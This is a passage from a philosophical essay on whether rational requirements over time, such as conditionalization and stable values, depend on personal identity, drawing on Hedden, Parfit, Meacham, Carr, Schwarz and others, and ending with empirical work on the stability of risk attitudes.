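The argument also applies to Reflection. Before she enters the machine, Pre is wondering how to interpret quantum mechanics, and someone tells her what Lefty and Righty will each believe about it. Whether she should defer to their opinions depends on how much they will know and how well they will reason, which she can judge without deciding whether she will survive. Yet Reflection covers Lefty's opinions only if Lefty will be her, and adding exceptions for future selves who are drunk or forgetful doesn't change this.

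Hedden allows that identity can matter as evidence. If you think two people told you the same thing, and then discover that one person told you twice, the second report should usually count for less. But he thinks this is because the two reports have a common cause. The second report would also count for less if it came from a different person who was merely repeating what the first had said.

Now suppose that Pre valued only happiness and that Lefty, through some fault in the machine, arrives valuing only money. Under the fixed-utility requirement, Lefty is irrational if she is Pre but not otherwise. This looks just as odd as the result about rain. In the case of belief, though, Hedden can say that Lefty's evidence, rather than her identity, settles what she ought to believe. If no evidence bears on basic values, there may be nothing comparable to settle what she ought to want. That would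 be a reason to doubt that she ought to want anything in particular, not a reason to think that what she ought to want depends on whether she is Pre.

### Replacing identity with something else

Meacham's successor relation offers a way to avoid the puzzle. Lefty and Righty are both successors of Pre, so both should start from her credences, whether or not either of them is her. One could use psychological continuity in the same way.

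Hedden replies that psychological continuity is as irrelevant as identity to whether Lefty's credences must fit Pre's. He holds that what a person ought to believe depends only on matters related to truth, such as her evidence, and psychological continuity with somebody in New York is normally no more evidence about the rain than identity with that person would be. I think this is his strongest point, because it does not depend on any unclarity about who Lefty is and applies even to the walker at breakfast.

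The successor relation creates a further complication for utilities. Suppose Pre cares only about her own happiness. Lefty and Righty are her exact duplicates, so Lefty will care only about Lefty's happiness and Righty only about Righty's. Lefty will highly value a world in which she flourishes and Righty is miserable, but Righty won't. They therefore can't both have kept Pre's utilities for worlds, although neither has changed in any way she could notice.

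One could repair the requirement by assigning utilities to Meacham's combinations of a world, a time and an individual. Both women could then keep Pre's values, since each would want the individual in her own position to be happy. But because each would have to keep matching Pre, they would have to have the same values for the rest of their lives, however differently those lives went. Their credences, though, could diverge as soon as they saw different things.

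### Fusion and degrees of connection

Fusion is the reverse of Pre's case. Suppose two people merge into one. If she conditionalized starting from one predecessor's credences, her credence in some proposition would be 1/3, and if she started from the other's, it would be 1/2. She can't have both credences, and Meacham proposes that hers may lie anywhere from 1/3 to 1/2. More exactly, her whole credence function must be a weighted average of the two that conditionalization would give her, but she may choose the weights.

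The strict fixed-utility requirement is no easier to apply. If one predecessor valued only happiness and the other only money, no utility function is a rescaling of both of theirs, so the new person would violate the requirement whatever she valued. A rule like Meacham's would let her use any weighted average. In the earlier example, a teaching job brings 10 units of happiness and £30,000, and a banking job brings 2 units and £80,000. If a unit of happiness and £10,000 each have a weight of 1/2, teaching is worth 6.5 and banking 5. If the weights are 1/4 for happiness and 3/4 for money, teaching is worth 4.75 and banking 6.5. So she could prefer either job. The only preferences she would have to keep are those that both predecessors shared.

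Hedden relies more on the fact that psychological continuity comes in degrees than on fusion. He doubts that we understand fusion, because it is unclear which of the two people's beliefs and desires the combined person would have.

Parfit, in *Later selves and moral principles*, explains how. Two stages of a person are *connected* by direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, an intention and the act that carries it out, or different expressions of a lasting trait. They are *continuous* if a chain of such links joins them. I may remember nothing of a day long ago and still be continuous with myself then, because on every day in between I remembered the day before. Connectedness can fade greatly while continuity remains. If a man lost a tenth of his remaining links to his twenty-year-old self each year, he would have about 12 per cent of them left at forty and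 less than 2 per cent at sixty.

Parfit compares a person to a nation. After the Norman Conquest, it may have been unclear whether the same nation still existed, but once we know how far its people and political system continued, there is nothing further to find out. On what he calls the Complex View, the same is true of a person's survival. On the Simple View, survival is a further fact, which must hold completely or not at all.

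If a person's ties to her past come in degrees, one would expect a requirement based on them to come in degrees too. Hedden doubts that anyone could turn this idea into a precise formula, though he admits he has no proof. It also seems arbitrary to him to set a cut-off, with the requirement applying in full above it and not at all below it.

It is easy to think of a formula. Let c be the degree of connectedness, from 0 to 1, and require the new credence in every proposition H to be within 1 − c of the old credence in H given E. This rule is conditionalization when c = 1 and requires nothing when c = 0. If c = 0.9, the walker's credence in rain after a forecast of showers may be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. But countless other formulas give the same results at 0 and 1. To choose between them, we would have to know why connectedness should matter to belief at all, which is the question Hedden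 already raises.

A graded requirement on utilities has its own defect, which is that it weakens the more drastically a person changes her values. Her values are a large part of her character, and lasting character traits are among the links that Parfit counts, so a more drastic change leaves her less connected to her earlier self. A small change might therefore violate the requirement, while a complete conversion would be partly excused.

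### Norm or condition

The traditional view treats conditionalization and constant utilities as norms, which a person can break while remaining the same person. They might instead be conditions for remaining the same person. Or they might be neither, because personal continuity places no constraint on attitudes over time.

If being the same person requires having the same values, then a person's values stay constant by definition. The critic who called Blandine irrational would have nobody to blame, because the would-be guitarist in the band and the physicist would be two different people, neither of whom changed her values.

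If being the same person required keeping exactly the same values, people would cease to exist far too often. The walker, for example, would have ceased to exist when she began to mind getting soaked less, and a different person would have gone out in the rain. The idea is more plausible if it concerns only a few values that are central to someone's life.

### The nobleman's promise

Parfit's story of the Russian nobleman, which Hedden adapted into his case of the two donations, tests that idea. The original version has no second donation. A young man in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Knowing that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse consent even if he later asks for it. He tells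 her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and to regard the man who asks as only his later self. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke the document.

Most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him. If so, and if the wife made her promise to the man now in front of her, she is free to consent. But Parfit thinks it might well seem to her that she has obligations to two different people, and that doing what her husband asks would betray the young man she married.

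Parfit rules out a simpler explanation, that the wife thinks her husband's judgement is clouded. If I ask you never to give me cigarettes and later beg for one, you may ignore me because addiction clouds my judgement, without thinking that I have become somebody else. Parfit stipulates that nothing clouds the husband's judgement and that the wife does not think otherwise. The remaining explanation is her feeling that the young man is no longer there to release her from her promise.

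I find it natural for her to feel this way. It does not follow that the young man has literally ceased to exist, and his plan assumes that he won't. If the man who inherited the estates were someone else, the young man would have been giving away a stranger's land, and his wife would be a widow. Parfit says the change is like a death only in certain ways, and he speaks of successive selves within one life.

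*Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) reserves the word "person" for questions of metaphysics and "agent" for questions of morality. In these terms, we could describe the nobleman as one person who was first one agent and later another.

On this description, the older man is not irrational for having changed, because the socialist agent was a socialist for as long as he existed and the later agent never was one. His wife and the peasants may be disappointed in him, but he has not violated any requirement of constancy. The definition of an agent does not settle whether one person may rationally be a series of agents with different values, so making constancy a condition of agency does not support the fixed-utility requirement for persons.

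The young man may still dread losing his ideals as he would dread death, and take precautions. His dread gives him a reason based on what he now values, like the job-seeker's reason to protect her concern for happiness. He might also try to bind himself by vowing to remain a socialist, but Parfit notices an asymmetry in promises. I can clearly promise to help you and all your later selves, because I can promise you that I will help other people. But if I say that I and all my later selves will help you, you might reasonably reply that I can bind only my present self. If that is right, the vow would do little to bind the man of sixty.

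Parfit assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, it is more plausible that the fact matters less. On the Complex View, it is then more plausible that commitments weaken as the connections between earlier and later selves weaken, but Parfit insists that the view does not entail this. We could still hold that later selves inherit the commitments of earlier ones, as some people think children inherit their parents' commitments. Anyone who bases a duty of constancy on loyalty to one's earlier self would have to defend a claim of this kind.

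### The no-constraints view

The no-constraints view combines two claims. The *metaphysical claim* is that any sequence of credences and utilities can belong to one person. The *normative claim* is that being one person does not by itself require one's credences or utilities at different times to be related in any particular way.

Whether the metaphysical claim is true depends on what personal continuity is. If a person goes wherever her living brain goes, she can survive any change in her attitudes. If survival requires psychological continuity, she could not survive suddenly losing all her memories, intentions and traits. But she could survive replacing them all gradually, and she could survive a sudden change in her utilities if enough of her memories, intentions and other traits remained. Blandine survives on either account.

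A person might be able to survive any change in her values and still be obliged not to change them, so the metaphysical claim does not entail the normative one. Similarly, a woman who has borrowed money remains the same person however much she repays, even if she repays nothing. Yet she owes the money because she is the person who borrowed it. The traditional view already assumes that people can survive changes in their values, so Bricker's observation that values change throughout life is no objection to it.

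The normative claim doesn't entail the metaphysical one either. Someone might think that a sufficiently violent change ends a person, and also that rationality places no demands on the changes that people survive. The two claims therefore allow four positions:

| | Being one person creates no requirement | Being one person creates requirements |
|---|---|---|
| **Any sequence of attitudes can belong to one person** | The no-constraints view | The traditional view |
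| **Some sequences cannot belong to one person** | Constancy, where it holds, is only a condition of identity | Large changes end the person, and some smaller ones are irrational |

In *Reasons without Persons*, Hedden holds that how you are, or believe you are, at other times plays no special role in what rationality requires of you now. This is stronger than the normative claim, because he also denies that past attitudes matter directly for any other reason. Someone could accept that being the same person creates no requirement and still think that, say, a shared project does. Hedden's view does not commit him to the metaphysical claim, and the argument from Pre and Lefty would lose its point if it relied on a theory of identity.

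### What still limits beliefs and values

If the normative claim is true, personal continuity supports neither conditionalization nor constant utilities. Even so, a person's evidence at each moment still limits what she may believe at that moment.

Hedden and Meacham both discuss a case from Arntzenius that separates the influence of present evidence from that of past credences. Two paths lead to Shangri La, and a fair coin toss decides which one you take. If the coin lands heads, you go by the mountains and will always remember them. If it lands tails, you go by the sea, but as you enter Shangri La the guardians replace your memory of the sea with one of the mountains. Suppose you go by the mountains. On the way, you are certain that the coin landed heads. Once you arrive, it seems that your credence in heads should fall to 1/2, because you would have the same apparent memories either way.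 But if you conditionalize, you will remain certain, since you have learned nothing new that bears on which route you took.

The traveller is clearly the same person throughout, but she doesn't seem rationally required to keep her earlier certainty once she can't tell whether her memory of the mountains is genuine. Hedden takes this to show that only present evidence matters.

Meacham is less sure of this verdict. He points out that it relies on the internalist assumption that what a person ought to believe depends only on what is now accessible to her. If conditionalization instead describes a kind of coherence between her credences at different times, losing access to the earlier ones is no objection to it.

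He also constructs a synchronic substitute for conditionalization. The traveller considers each credence function she might have had before, works out what her credences would be if she conditionalized from it, and averages the results, weighting each by her present credence that she had that function. In Shangri La, this makes her credence in heads equal to her credence that she was previously certain of heads. But she was certain of heads if and only if the coin landed heads, so the rule allows any credence in heads. To get 1/2, she needs a further principle, such as that credences should match known chances. The rule still fixes how she divides her credence in heads among the more specific possibilities in which the coin landed heads.

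Evidence limits a person's credences more tightly when fewer priors are rational. Suppose that the walker's evidence after the forecast permits any credence in rain from 0.4 to 0.7. On the no-constraints view, she may then drift from 0.6 to 0.4 between the toast and the coffee, but she may not drop to 0.05. If only one prior is rational, as Hedden believes, she may not change her credence until her evidence changes. The same limits apply to Lefty, Righty and the walker's neighbour when they have the same evidence.

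Utilities have a comparable limit only if some values are correct, or at least better supported than others. If Hume was right that evidence has no bearing on basic desires, any utilities that are coherent at a time are permitted. The job-seeker could then value happiness on Monday, money on Tuesday and happiness again on Wednesday without violating any requirement of rationality, though she would get little done.

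If, as Hedden believes, there is a single correct set of preferences among worlds, a fully rational person's preferences would stay constant. But this would not be because she is the same person over time, since her neighbour ought to have the same preferences. On an intermediate view, reasons might rule out some values, such as a love of cruelty, and leave the rest open. A fully rational person could then move freely among the remaining values.

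A person may have reason to take her past values into account even if rationality doesn't require her values to stay the same. If Blandine thinks some pursuits really are more worthwhile than others, her years of longing to play in a band are some evidence that playing in one is worthwhile. But the same longing in a friend would be evidence too. And by Hedden's reasoning about testimony, ten years of her own longing should count for less than the independent judgements of ten people, because each year's longing was largely caused by the previous year's.

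### Positions in between

Many people would like to keep conditionalization and drop the fixed-utility requirement. Personal continuity alone cannot justify this, since the walker is as much the same person when she forms beliefs as when she forms desires. The justification would have to come from a difference between belief and desire.

Meacham treats credences and utilities alike in *Binding and Its Consequences*, where he asks when someone who follows a decision rule would choose, by that rule, to go on following it. He sets aside agents who expect to forget how a coin landed, because they will later act on faulty credences. He also sets aside an agent who values happiness but expects to end up valuing only money. For the rest of the discussion, he considers only agents who believe that they will conditionalize and that their utilities will stay the same. He uses these restrictions to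 select cases that fairly test a rule, and does not defend either as a requirement on rational people.

Easwaran and Stern take another intermediate position, on which coherence over time depends on people's circumstances. They hold that the pressure to cohere comes from shared values and the ability to coordinate. They add that some groups of people have as much reason to cohere as the stages of one person usually do, and that some stages of one person are as free to differ as the members of a group usually are.

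This gives sensible results for Lefty and Righty. Suppose they inherit Pre's savings in a joint account and can telephone each other. They have reason to settle on a common opinion before betting on the rain in New York, although neither is the other's successor. If they divide the money and lose touch, they no longer have that reason. It doesn't matter in either case which of them, if either, is Pre. So Easwaran and Stern can accept the normative claim while rejecting Hedden's view that all rational requirements are synchronic.

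The last position in the table is harder to defend. On that view, a person who comes to care slightly less about getting wet may be irrational, but Saul is not, because his conversion on the road to Damascus brought a new person into existence. Someone halfway through a change of values could then escape criticism by completing it. A defender could say that Saul's change is bad in some other way, perhaps because it destroys somebody, but that is no longer an objection about incoherence.

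### Must rational requirements be impersonal?

One reply to Hedden is that his argument also threatens synchronic requirements. It is irrational for one agent to believe both P and its negation, but not for one agent to believe P while another believes its negation. So we need to know how many agents there are before we can apply even this requirement.

In *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, Hedden accepts that many rational requirements depend on identity at a time, and that in some puzzle cases it is unclear whether we have one agent or several. He rejects several criteria for settling such cases and proposes that there are vastly more agents than we might have thought. A defender of diachronic requirements might try the same approach with Pre, counting Pre and Lefty as one extended agent and Pre and Righty as another, each of which would have to be coherent over time. This would remove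 the need to decide whether Lefty or Righty is really Pre, but it would not answer Hedden's other question, why belonging to the same extended agent should matter to what Lefty believes about rain.

A different reply starts from the fact that we criticize people both for the combinations of attitudes they have at a moment and for how they form, reconsider and revise those attitudes. Reasoning takes time, and someone can do it badly even if nothing is wrong with her state at any single moment. She may, for instance, reopen a settled question every few minutes, or abandon a line of thought just before it reaches an unwelcome conclusion. A requirement on such processes is diachronic, but it need not mention personal identity. If Pre enters the machine halfway through a calculation and Lefty finishes it carelessly, we can fault the reasoning without first deciding whether one person did all of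 it.

This seems to me a good answer to the argument from puzzle cases, because it shows that a requirement can be impersonal without being synchronic. Hedden could still appeal to internalism and hold that what Lefty ought to believe now depends only on her present state of mind. But that is a claim about which beliefs she should have, and one can accept it and still hold that she reached hers by careless reasoning.

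Requirements on reasoning would apply to some changes of value. The job-seeker might violate them if she reversed her values every day because she could not stop reconsidering them, or if she came to value money through wishful thinking. But they would not require her to keep the values she has, just as a requirement to calculate carefully does not determine what answer Lefty should get. And they would not apply to Blandine if she lost her wish to play in a band without reconsidering anything, because that change involved no reasoning.

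## Judgements about fickle people

Some changes of mind look plainly irrational even though they involve no reasoning. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who keeps changing his mind about how to interpret quantum mechanics. At breakfast he is fairly sure of Everett's interpretation, on which there are many universes. By mid-morning he has switched to the Copenhagen interpretation, and by lunch to the de Broglie–Bohm theory. At afternoon tea he is convinced that some hidden-variable approach must be right. He gains no evidence that would explain these switches.

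Meanwhile, physicists and philosophers at a conference in Frankfurt are defending at least a dozen such views, and none of these people need be irrational. Hedden denies that the contrast with Frank shows that a person has to agree with herself over time in a way that she does not have to agree with other people. He thinks the people at the conference may disagree because they have different evidence, whereas Frank has the same evidence all day. On his view, if they all had the same evidence, they would have to agree too.

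To compare beliefs with values, we need someone who changes her ultimate values as often as Frank changes his beliefs about physics. Suppose Flora is deciding where to leave her savings. At breakfast she wants above all to preserve a forest, by mid-morning to build a concert hall, at lunch to pay for medical research, and at tea to restore a cathedral. She knows exactly what each gift would achieve, and none of it will happen until after her death, so she isn't choosing for her own enjoyment. Her utilities for worlds therefore change each time, although she learns nothing. She signs nothing until the evening, so she loses nothing by changing her mind.

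Flora seems at least as odd as Frank. But four donors who each favour one of her causes could know all the same facts, and discuss them at length, without any of them seeming irrational. So Hedden's explanation of the contrast between Frank and the physicists is harder to apply to her. If Flora's changes were irrational because her evidence stayed the same all day, the donors' disagreement would also be irrational, because they share the same evidence.

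Frank and Flora also seem to differ if each changes only once. Suppose Frank switches from the Copenhagen interpretation to Everett's at forty, without new evidence or a new argument, and stays there. He still seems to have made a mistake. If Flora switches from valuing forests to valuing concert halls at forty and stays there, she is like Blandine, and many people would say only that she now cares about something else. This suggests that the original Flora troubles us mostly because she changes so quickly and so often.

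The speed of a change in values may matter because a person has to care about something for more than an hour to count as valuing it. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, imagines a creature made by joining one-second segments of many rational people in random order. He thinks we would not recognize it as an agent, let alone a rational one. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, quotes Sarah Moss's related suggestion that when someone changes her mind quickly, unreflectively and repeatedly, we may suspect that she has not really changed it. If Flora has only passing enthusiasms, her utilities may have been the same all along, and her case would not test the fixed-utility requirement.

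### One rational answer

Hedden's explanation of Frank's case relies on a principle he calls *Uniqueness*, that for any body of total evidence only one state of belief is rational. He explains in the book chapter *Replacing Diachronic Principles* (2015) that anyone who accepts Uniqueness can condemn wild swings of opinion without a diachronic principle. Frank has had four different sets of credences on the same evidence, so at least three of them were irrational when he had them.

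On this account, Frank is irrational because of the opinions he holds at particular times, not because he changes them. He may be rational for an hour or two, unlike a colleague who holds one unsupported interpretation all day. If he switches on a whim from an unsupported opinion to the supported one, he ends up believing what he should.

Hedden can still criticize the whim, because he distinguishes what a person ought to believe from whether she believes it on the right basis. But he treats the first question as fundamental, and Lenman thinks this leaves out too much. Lenman imagines a Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs and decisions at random and, by coincidence, arrives at the uniquely rational answer every time. He says she is surely not rational. According to Lenman, Hedden acknowledges that his view accounts less easily for the basis of a belief, which may depend on a person's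 general dispositions and on how she deliberated.

Hedden defends the parallel principle for preferences among worlds more tentatively. He starts from the claim that a person ought to prefer A to B if and only if she believes A is better. He then suggests that the fundamental facts about value are a priori, meaning that we can know them without any particular evidence, and that an ideally rational person is certain of every a priori truth. It follows that all ideally rational people are certain which of two worlds is better, and rank them the same way.

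If this argument works, at most one of Flora's four rankings is rational. But the same is then true of the four donors' rankings, so at least three of the donors are irrational, however carefully they have thought. Lenman calls the argument "breathtakingly quick and dirty". He doubts that any interesting facts about value are independent of human nature and society. He also asks what it means for a person's evidence to entail such facts, since few philosophers now think that anyone can derive them from logic and ordinary facts alone.

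Hedden's two principles cover both credences and utilities, but they keep utilities constant only for someone who is already fully rational. If Flora has the wrong ranking at breakfast, she should change it.

### Indifference to Tuesdays

Hedden uses an example of Parfit's to argue that rationality limits what people may ultimately prefer. A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, and equally about all parts of his future, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. On Monday, he would rather have ten hours of agony on Tuesday than one hour on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Most people find his preferences irrational, even though the preferences he has at any one time need not be inconsistent with each other.

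Lenman objects that the man seems irrational here because his attitude changes over time. On Monday the man doesn't care about Tuesday's pain, but on Tuesday he cares about it a great deal. Hedden holds elsewhere that such instability is unfortunate but not irrational, so he can't also count it as the man's mistake. We could remove the instability by supposing that the man is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. But Lenman, following Sharon Street, thinks such a person would be so strange that, once we seriously tried to imagine him, we could not confidently call him irrational.

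Lenman is right that the example includes a reversal, but that may not be all that is wrong with the man. Suppose that on Monday he chooses the ten hours of agony, then dies unexpectedly that night. His attitude never reverses, yet it still seems foolish to have chosen so much more pain because of the day it would come. The consistently indifferent man is also an inexact comparison, because removing the reversal changes what his Tuesdays are like. If he doesn't mind a sensation while he is having it, it isn't clear that he is in agony.

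Even if Hedden is right about Tuesdays, ruling out one strange pattern of concern still leaves more than one permissible set of values. Flora could say something sensible in favour of each of her four causes, but the man can say nothing in favour of ignoring Tuesdays. Lenman notes that Hedden does not insist on the strongest form of his principle and thinks it is compatible with subjectivism about value. But if what it is rational to prefer can vary from person to person, it might also vary for Flora between morning and afternoon.

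### Lost evidence

Carr (2015) argues in *Don't Stop Believing* that there are real diachronic norms for belief. Her main example is a man with strong opinions about whether capital punishment deters crime. He learns of a study that counts against his view, so he should become less confident. Instead, without meaning to, he completely forgets the study and remains as confident as before.

Uniqueness cannot explain what is wrong with him. Once he has lost the study, it is no longer part of his present evidence, and his confidence may be exactly what the remaining evidence supports. Carr concludes that his fault lies in how his beliefs changed over time. She prefers a norm she calls *diachronic evidentialism*, which says that a person should change her beliefs only by updating on new evidence. This norm also rules out Frank's switches, whether or not his evidence permits several interpretations.

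She adds the case of a woman whose beliefs change almost completely at random every minute. A minute ago the woman would have said she came from Orlando, now she would say Paris, and in another minute she will say Guelph. At each moment her beliefs are coherent and fit her evidence. Anyone who thinks all requirements are synchronic has to call her ideally rational, but the woman seems to be doing worse than someone with more stable opinions.

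One might reply that diachronic evidentialism makes forgetting irrational, when it is only a misfortune, as Timothy Williamson has said. Carr answers that forgetting at least falls short of an ideal. People also fail to believe everything that follows logically from what they believe, and nobody abandons logical consistency as an ideal for that reason. The forgetful person may not be to blame, but neither is someone who can't help believing contradictions, and that person is still not ideally rational.

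A harder question for Carr is whether a person should sometimes give up information to get better information. She describes a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have a 3/4 chance of landing heads. A woman learns that it landed heads, and her colleague learns whether it is fair. The woman can use a machine to replace her credences with her colleague's, but then she will no longer know how the coin landed.

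Suppose we measure her accuracy by adding the squared errors of her credences in "the coin is fair" and "it landed heads". After learning that it landed heads, she has a credence of 0.4 that it is fair, so she expects an error of 0.24 on the first question and none on the second. Her colleague makes no error on the first question, but has a credence in heads of 0.5 if the coin is fair and 0.75 if it isn't. She therefore expects her colleague's total error to be 0.4 × 0.5² + 0.6 × 0.25², or about 0.14. So she expects the swap to make her more accurate, although it would violate conditionalization.

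Carr leaves a defender of conditionalization two possible replies. The defender can say that using the machine may be a good idea even if the resulting change of belief isn't rational, or she can adopt a looser norm that allows such exchanges. Frank could still count as irrational under a looser norm, because he has no reason to expect any of his switches to bring him closer to the truth.

### Evidence that deteriorates

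Schwarz argues that a person should sometimes keep a belief even when her current evidence no longer supports it. In one of his cases, a woman and her friend Pedro fall asleep, and an experimenter tosses a coin with a 99% chance of heads. If it lands heads, he puts the woman in one of a hundred rooms and divides Pedro into 99 copies, who wake in the others. If it lands tails, he puts Pedro in one room and divides her into 99 copies. Before going to sleep, she should have a credence of 0.99 in heads. When she wakes, she knows all this and can tell that she is not a copy of Pedro.

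Now set aside what she used to believe and ask what her present evidence supports. If the coin landed heads, only one of the hundred people waking up is not a Pedro, and if it landed tails, 99 of them are not. If she is equally likely to be in any of the rooms, her evidence supports heads to degree

(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 1/2.

Schwarz thinks she should still keep her credence of 0.99. She knew the set-up in advance, and she has learned nothing that she would earlier have thought relevant to the coin.

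She may seem to have learned something relevant, since people do not survive being divided and she is still here. Schwarz replies that the same reasoning would refute interpretations of quantum mechanics on which people constantly undergo a kind of division, and we can't refute those just by noticing that we still exist. A defender of Hedden could instead deny that she is equally likely to be in any of the rooms. Schwarz considers a prior that would give the one undivided person half the probability, but sees no motivation for it.

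He also points out how someone could abuse a rule that considers only present evidence. A man finds a lump in his neck that may be cancer, and he arranges for someone to make a hundred duplicates of him, all with harmless lumps. If he then considers only his present evidence, he should become nearly certain that he is a duplicate and that his lump is therefore harmless, even though making duplicates is no way to find out whether he has cancer.

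Someone who believes that all rational requirements are synchronic may ask why the man should consult his old opinions when he can now draw only on his present state of mind. Schwarz answers that a rule such as conditionalization describes how a state of belief should develop, and doesn't tell someone to look up her old credences and adopt them. If you watch somebody put two apples in an empty box and then take one out, you should believe that one is left, because you should have kept the information that two went in. Schwarz counts the woman's later copies as "her" for this purpose without settling who is identical to whom, so Hedden's argument from puzzle cases does not refute him.

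Carr and Schwarz discuss belief, and their norms forbid only changes without suitable grounds. One could similarly propose that a person should change her utilities only on new evidence. If no evidence bears on basic values, this norm is equivalent to the fixed-utility requirement. But the norm for beliefs has a rationale that the norm for utilities would lack. A person who discards a study loses information about the world and can expect her opinions to become less accurate. Blandine need not have lost any information when she stopped wanting to play in a band.

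### Hiding a change of heart

Doody leaves open whether there are diachronic norms and tries to explain why there would seem to be some even if there were none. He starts with a woman on a game show. One box contains a skiing holiday and another a beach holiday, and she knows which is which. She can put a $50 voucher in either box, and a moment later she chooses a box to take home. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher in that box. Then she comes to prefer skiing, takes the other box and loses the $50.

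Each of her choices can be reasonable when she makes it, even though together they look silly. She should put the voucher with the beach holiday as long as she thinks she is at least as likely to want that holiday as the other when the time comes.

In a second version, the prizes are a cruise and a stay on a ranch, and the woman prefers the ranch throughout. She and the audience know that a die roll gave the ranch a five in six chance of being in box B, so she puts the voucher there. The ranch turns out to be in box A, so she takes that box. Again she ends up $50 worse off than she could have been, but she doesn't seem irrational.

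Doody thinks we judge the two women differently because only the first could have hidden her misfortune. If she had taken the beach holiday, everyone would have assumed that she had wanted it all along. He suggests that people depend heavily on cooperation, and that someone whose preferences keep changing makes a poor partner because she is hard to predict. People have therefore come to want their conduct to fit a flattering and believable story, even when nobody is watching. When the first woman takes the skiing holiday, she gives up such a story for a slight preference. If she cares enough about the story, her choice is irrational by her own standards at that moment, even if there are no diachronic norms.

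This also explains why we are gentler with people who change their deepest values. Doody discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. In Doody's version, he joins the army, completes his training and then goes home. Much more is at stake than in a choice of holiday, and it would be selfish of him to stay in the army for the sake of his image. Months have also passed, which makes it easier to accept that he has changed. And if his core values have changed, he may want to disown his earlier conduct instead of fitting it into a single story. Blandine could do the same, but this would be less convincing from Flora, who has had four stories in one day.

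Doody raises the objection that an asocial alien would not care about looking consistent, but would still seem irrational if it made the same choices as the first woman. He replies that we should not trust our judgement about the alien, because we call people irrational partly to press them to become more predictable, and we may be unable to stop treating the alien as one of us.

His explanation seems to work better for choices and preferences than for beliefs. It could cover Frank, who would be an exasperating colleague. But the man who lost the study of capital punishment has held the same opinion throughout, so anyone would think him steady, and we still fault him. A concern with looking consistent therefore can't account for all our judgements about belief, though it may account for much of our unease about Flora. It gives her a reason to avoid visible changes when she easily can, but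 no reason to keep her values constant.

### Keeping to a plan

Michael Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, bases a limited kind of stability on the fact that people make plans. He considers someone who decides in the morning how she will answer questions at an evening interview. She relies on her later self to fill in the details, and in the evening she builds on what she decided earlier. Bratman compares this to two people acting together, each adjusting to the other. If Sartre's young man decides to stay with his mother and then switches to fighting, though he thinks throughout that neither option is better, he breaks this connection between his earlier and later selves. He then governs himself less well over time, even though he may govern himself at each moment.

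In *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, Luca Ferrero (2012) reports Bratman's proposal that in such cases it is irrational to form an intention, remain confident that one's grounds for it are adequate, and then abandon it when the time comes to act. Ferrero finds this norm too conservative. If the young man's two options are still equally well supported after he has made his plans, he does nothing irrational by switching, since he again intends something he has adequate grounds to do. Constant switching would waste time and effort, but that supports a general policy of sticking to one's plans and does not make each switch irrational.

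Even Bratman's norm applies to Flora only if she thinks all day that her four causes are equally worthy and merely keeps changing her plan for the will. In that case she violates the norm, but her utilities may be constant. If her values really change, then by mid-morning she no longer regards her grounds for choosing the forest as adequate, and she can abandon her plan without violating the norm. Ferrero similarly places Parfit's Russian nobleman, whose ideals change massively and permanently, outside the scope of such requirements.

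Bratman does ask for some resistance to temporary changes. Suppose a man resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party, knowing that he will want more there and regret it afterwards. If he also cares about governing his own life over time, this concern may tip the balance in favour of his resolution, even while he is tempted. But Bratman accepts that other concerns can outweigh it, as when someone decisively rejects an earlier plan.

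Ferrero (2014), in *Diachronic Structural Rationality*, looks for a diachronic requirement that applies whatever a person cares about, and he finds only a modest one. People keep most of their attitudes without forming them afresh each day, and they could not learn much otherwise. They may reject an attitude they have kept if they suspect that memory has distorted it or that they formed it badly. Rejecting it without such a suspicion is irrational, and Frank does this if he simply throws out his morning's conclusion at lunch. Ferrero would not call the man who loses the study irrational, because he, unlike Carr, treats forgetting as a failure of memory and not as a kind of irrationality.

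Ferrero applies this requirement to beliefs, has doubts about extending it to intentions, and denies that desires as such have to be stable. He bases the difference on what each attitude is for. The purpose of inquiry is to form an accurate picture of the world everybody shares, so a sound conclusion is as useful to a person tomorrow, or to somebody else, as to her today. Intentions have to suit what a person cares about when she acts, and what she cares about can change enormously while she remains the same person.

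This is a principled reason for treating beliefs and desires differently, but it may not apply to every value. Suppose a woman concludes after years of thought that understanding nature is more worthwhile than performing music, and one morning she dismisses the conclusion although she doesn't doubt her memory or her reasoning. She has violated Ferrero's requirement if the conclusion was a belief about what is worthwhile, but not if she still believes it and has only lost interest in physics.

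Ferrero thinks that most people nevertheless have strong practical reasons to keep their aims fairly stable, because long projects need aims that last. These reasons depend on a person's circumstances, and he sees no obvious reason to measure the benefits over a whole life instead of over long parts of it. A woman who took up new values every fifteen years could still finish most of what she began, whereas Flora probably wouldn't finish even a letter to her solicitor.

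## Studies of how people change and whom they count as the same

Psychologists and economists can partly measure how much real people's values change. They can't ask anyone to rate complete worlds, so they ask about narrower things, such as willingness to take risks, and repeat the questions years later. Other researchers have asked people whether someone who has changed greatly, like Parfit's Russian nobleman, is still the same person.

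### Attitudes to risk over time

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents. The surveys contained 358 measures of three kinds. Some asked people how willing they were to take risks, some asked how often they did risky things such as smoking or drinking, and some gave them a task, such as choosing between lotteries.

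Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. It averaged 0.61 for self-described willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reported behaviour and only 0.25 for the tasks. With a reliability of 0.25, the correlation between people's scores in two sessions (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation) would be only about 0.25 even if nobody's attitude to risk had changed. Differences in people's choices between lotteries from one year to another are therefore poor evidence that the people have changed.

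Self-reports are better evidence. The correlations between sessions fall substantially as the gap between them grows, which constant random error would not produce. People's willingness to take risks therefore seems to shift over the years. It is somewhat less stable than the major personality traits, and most stable in middle age.

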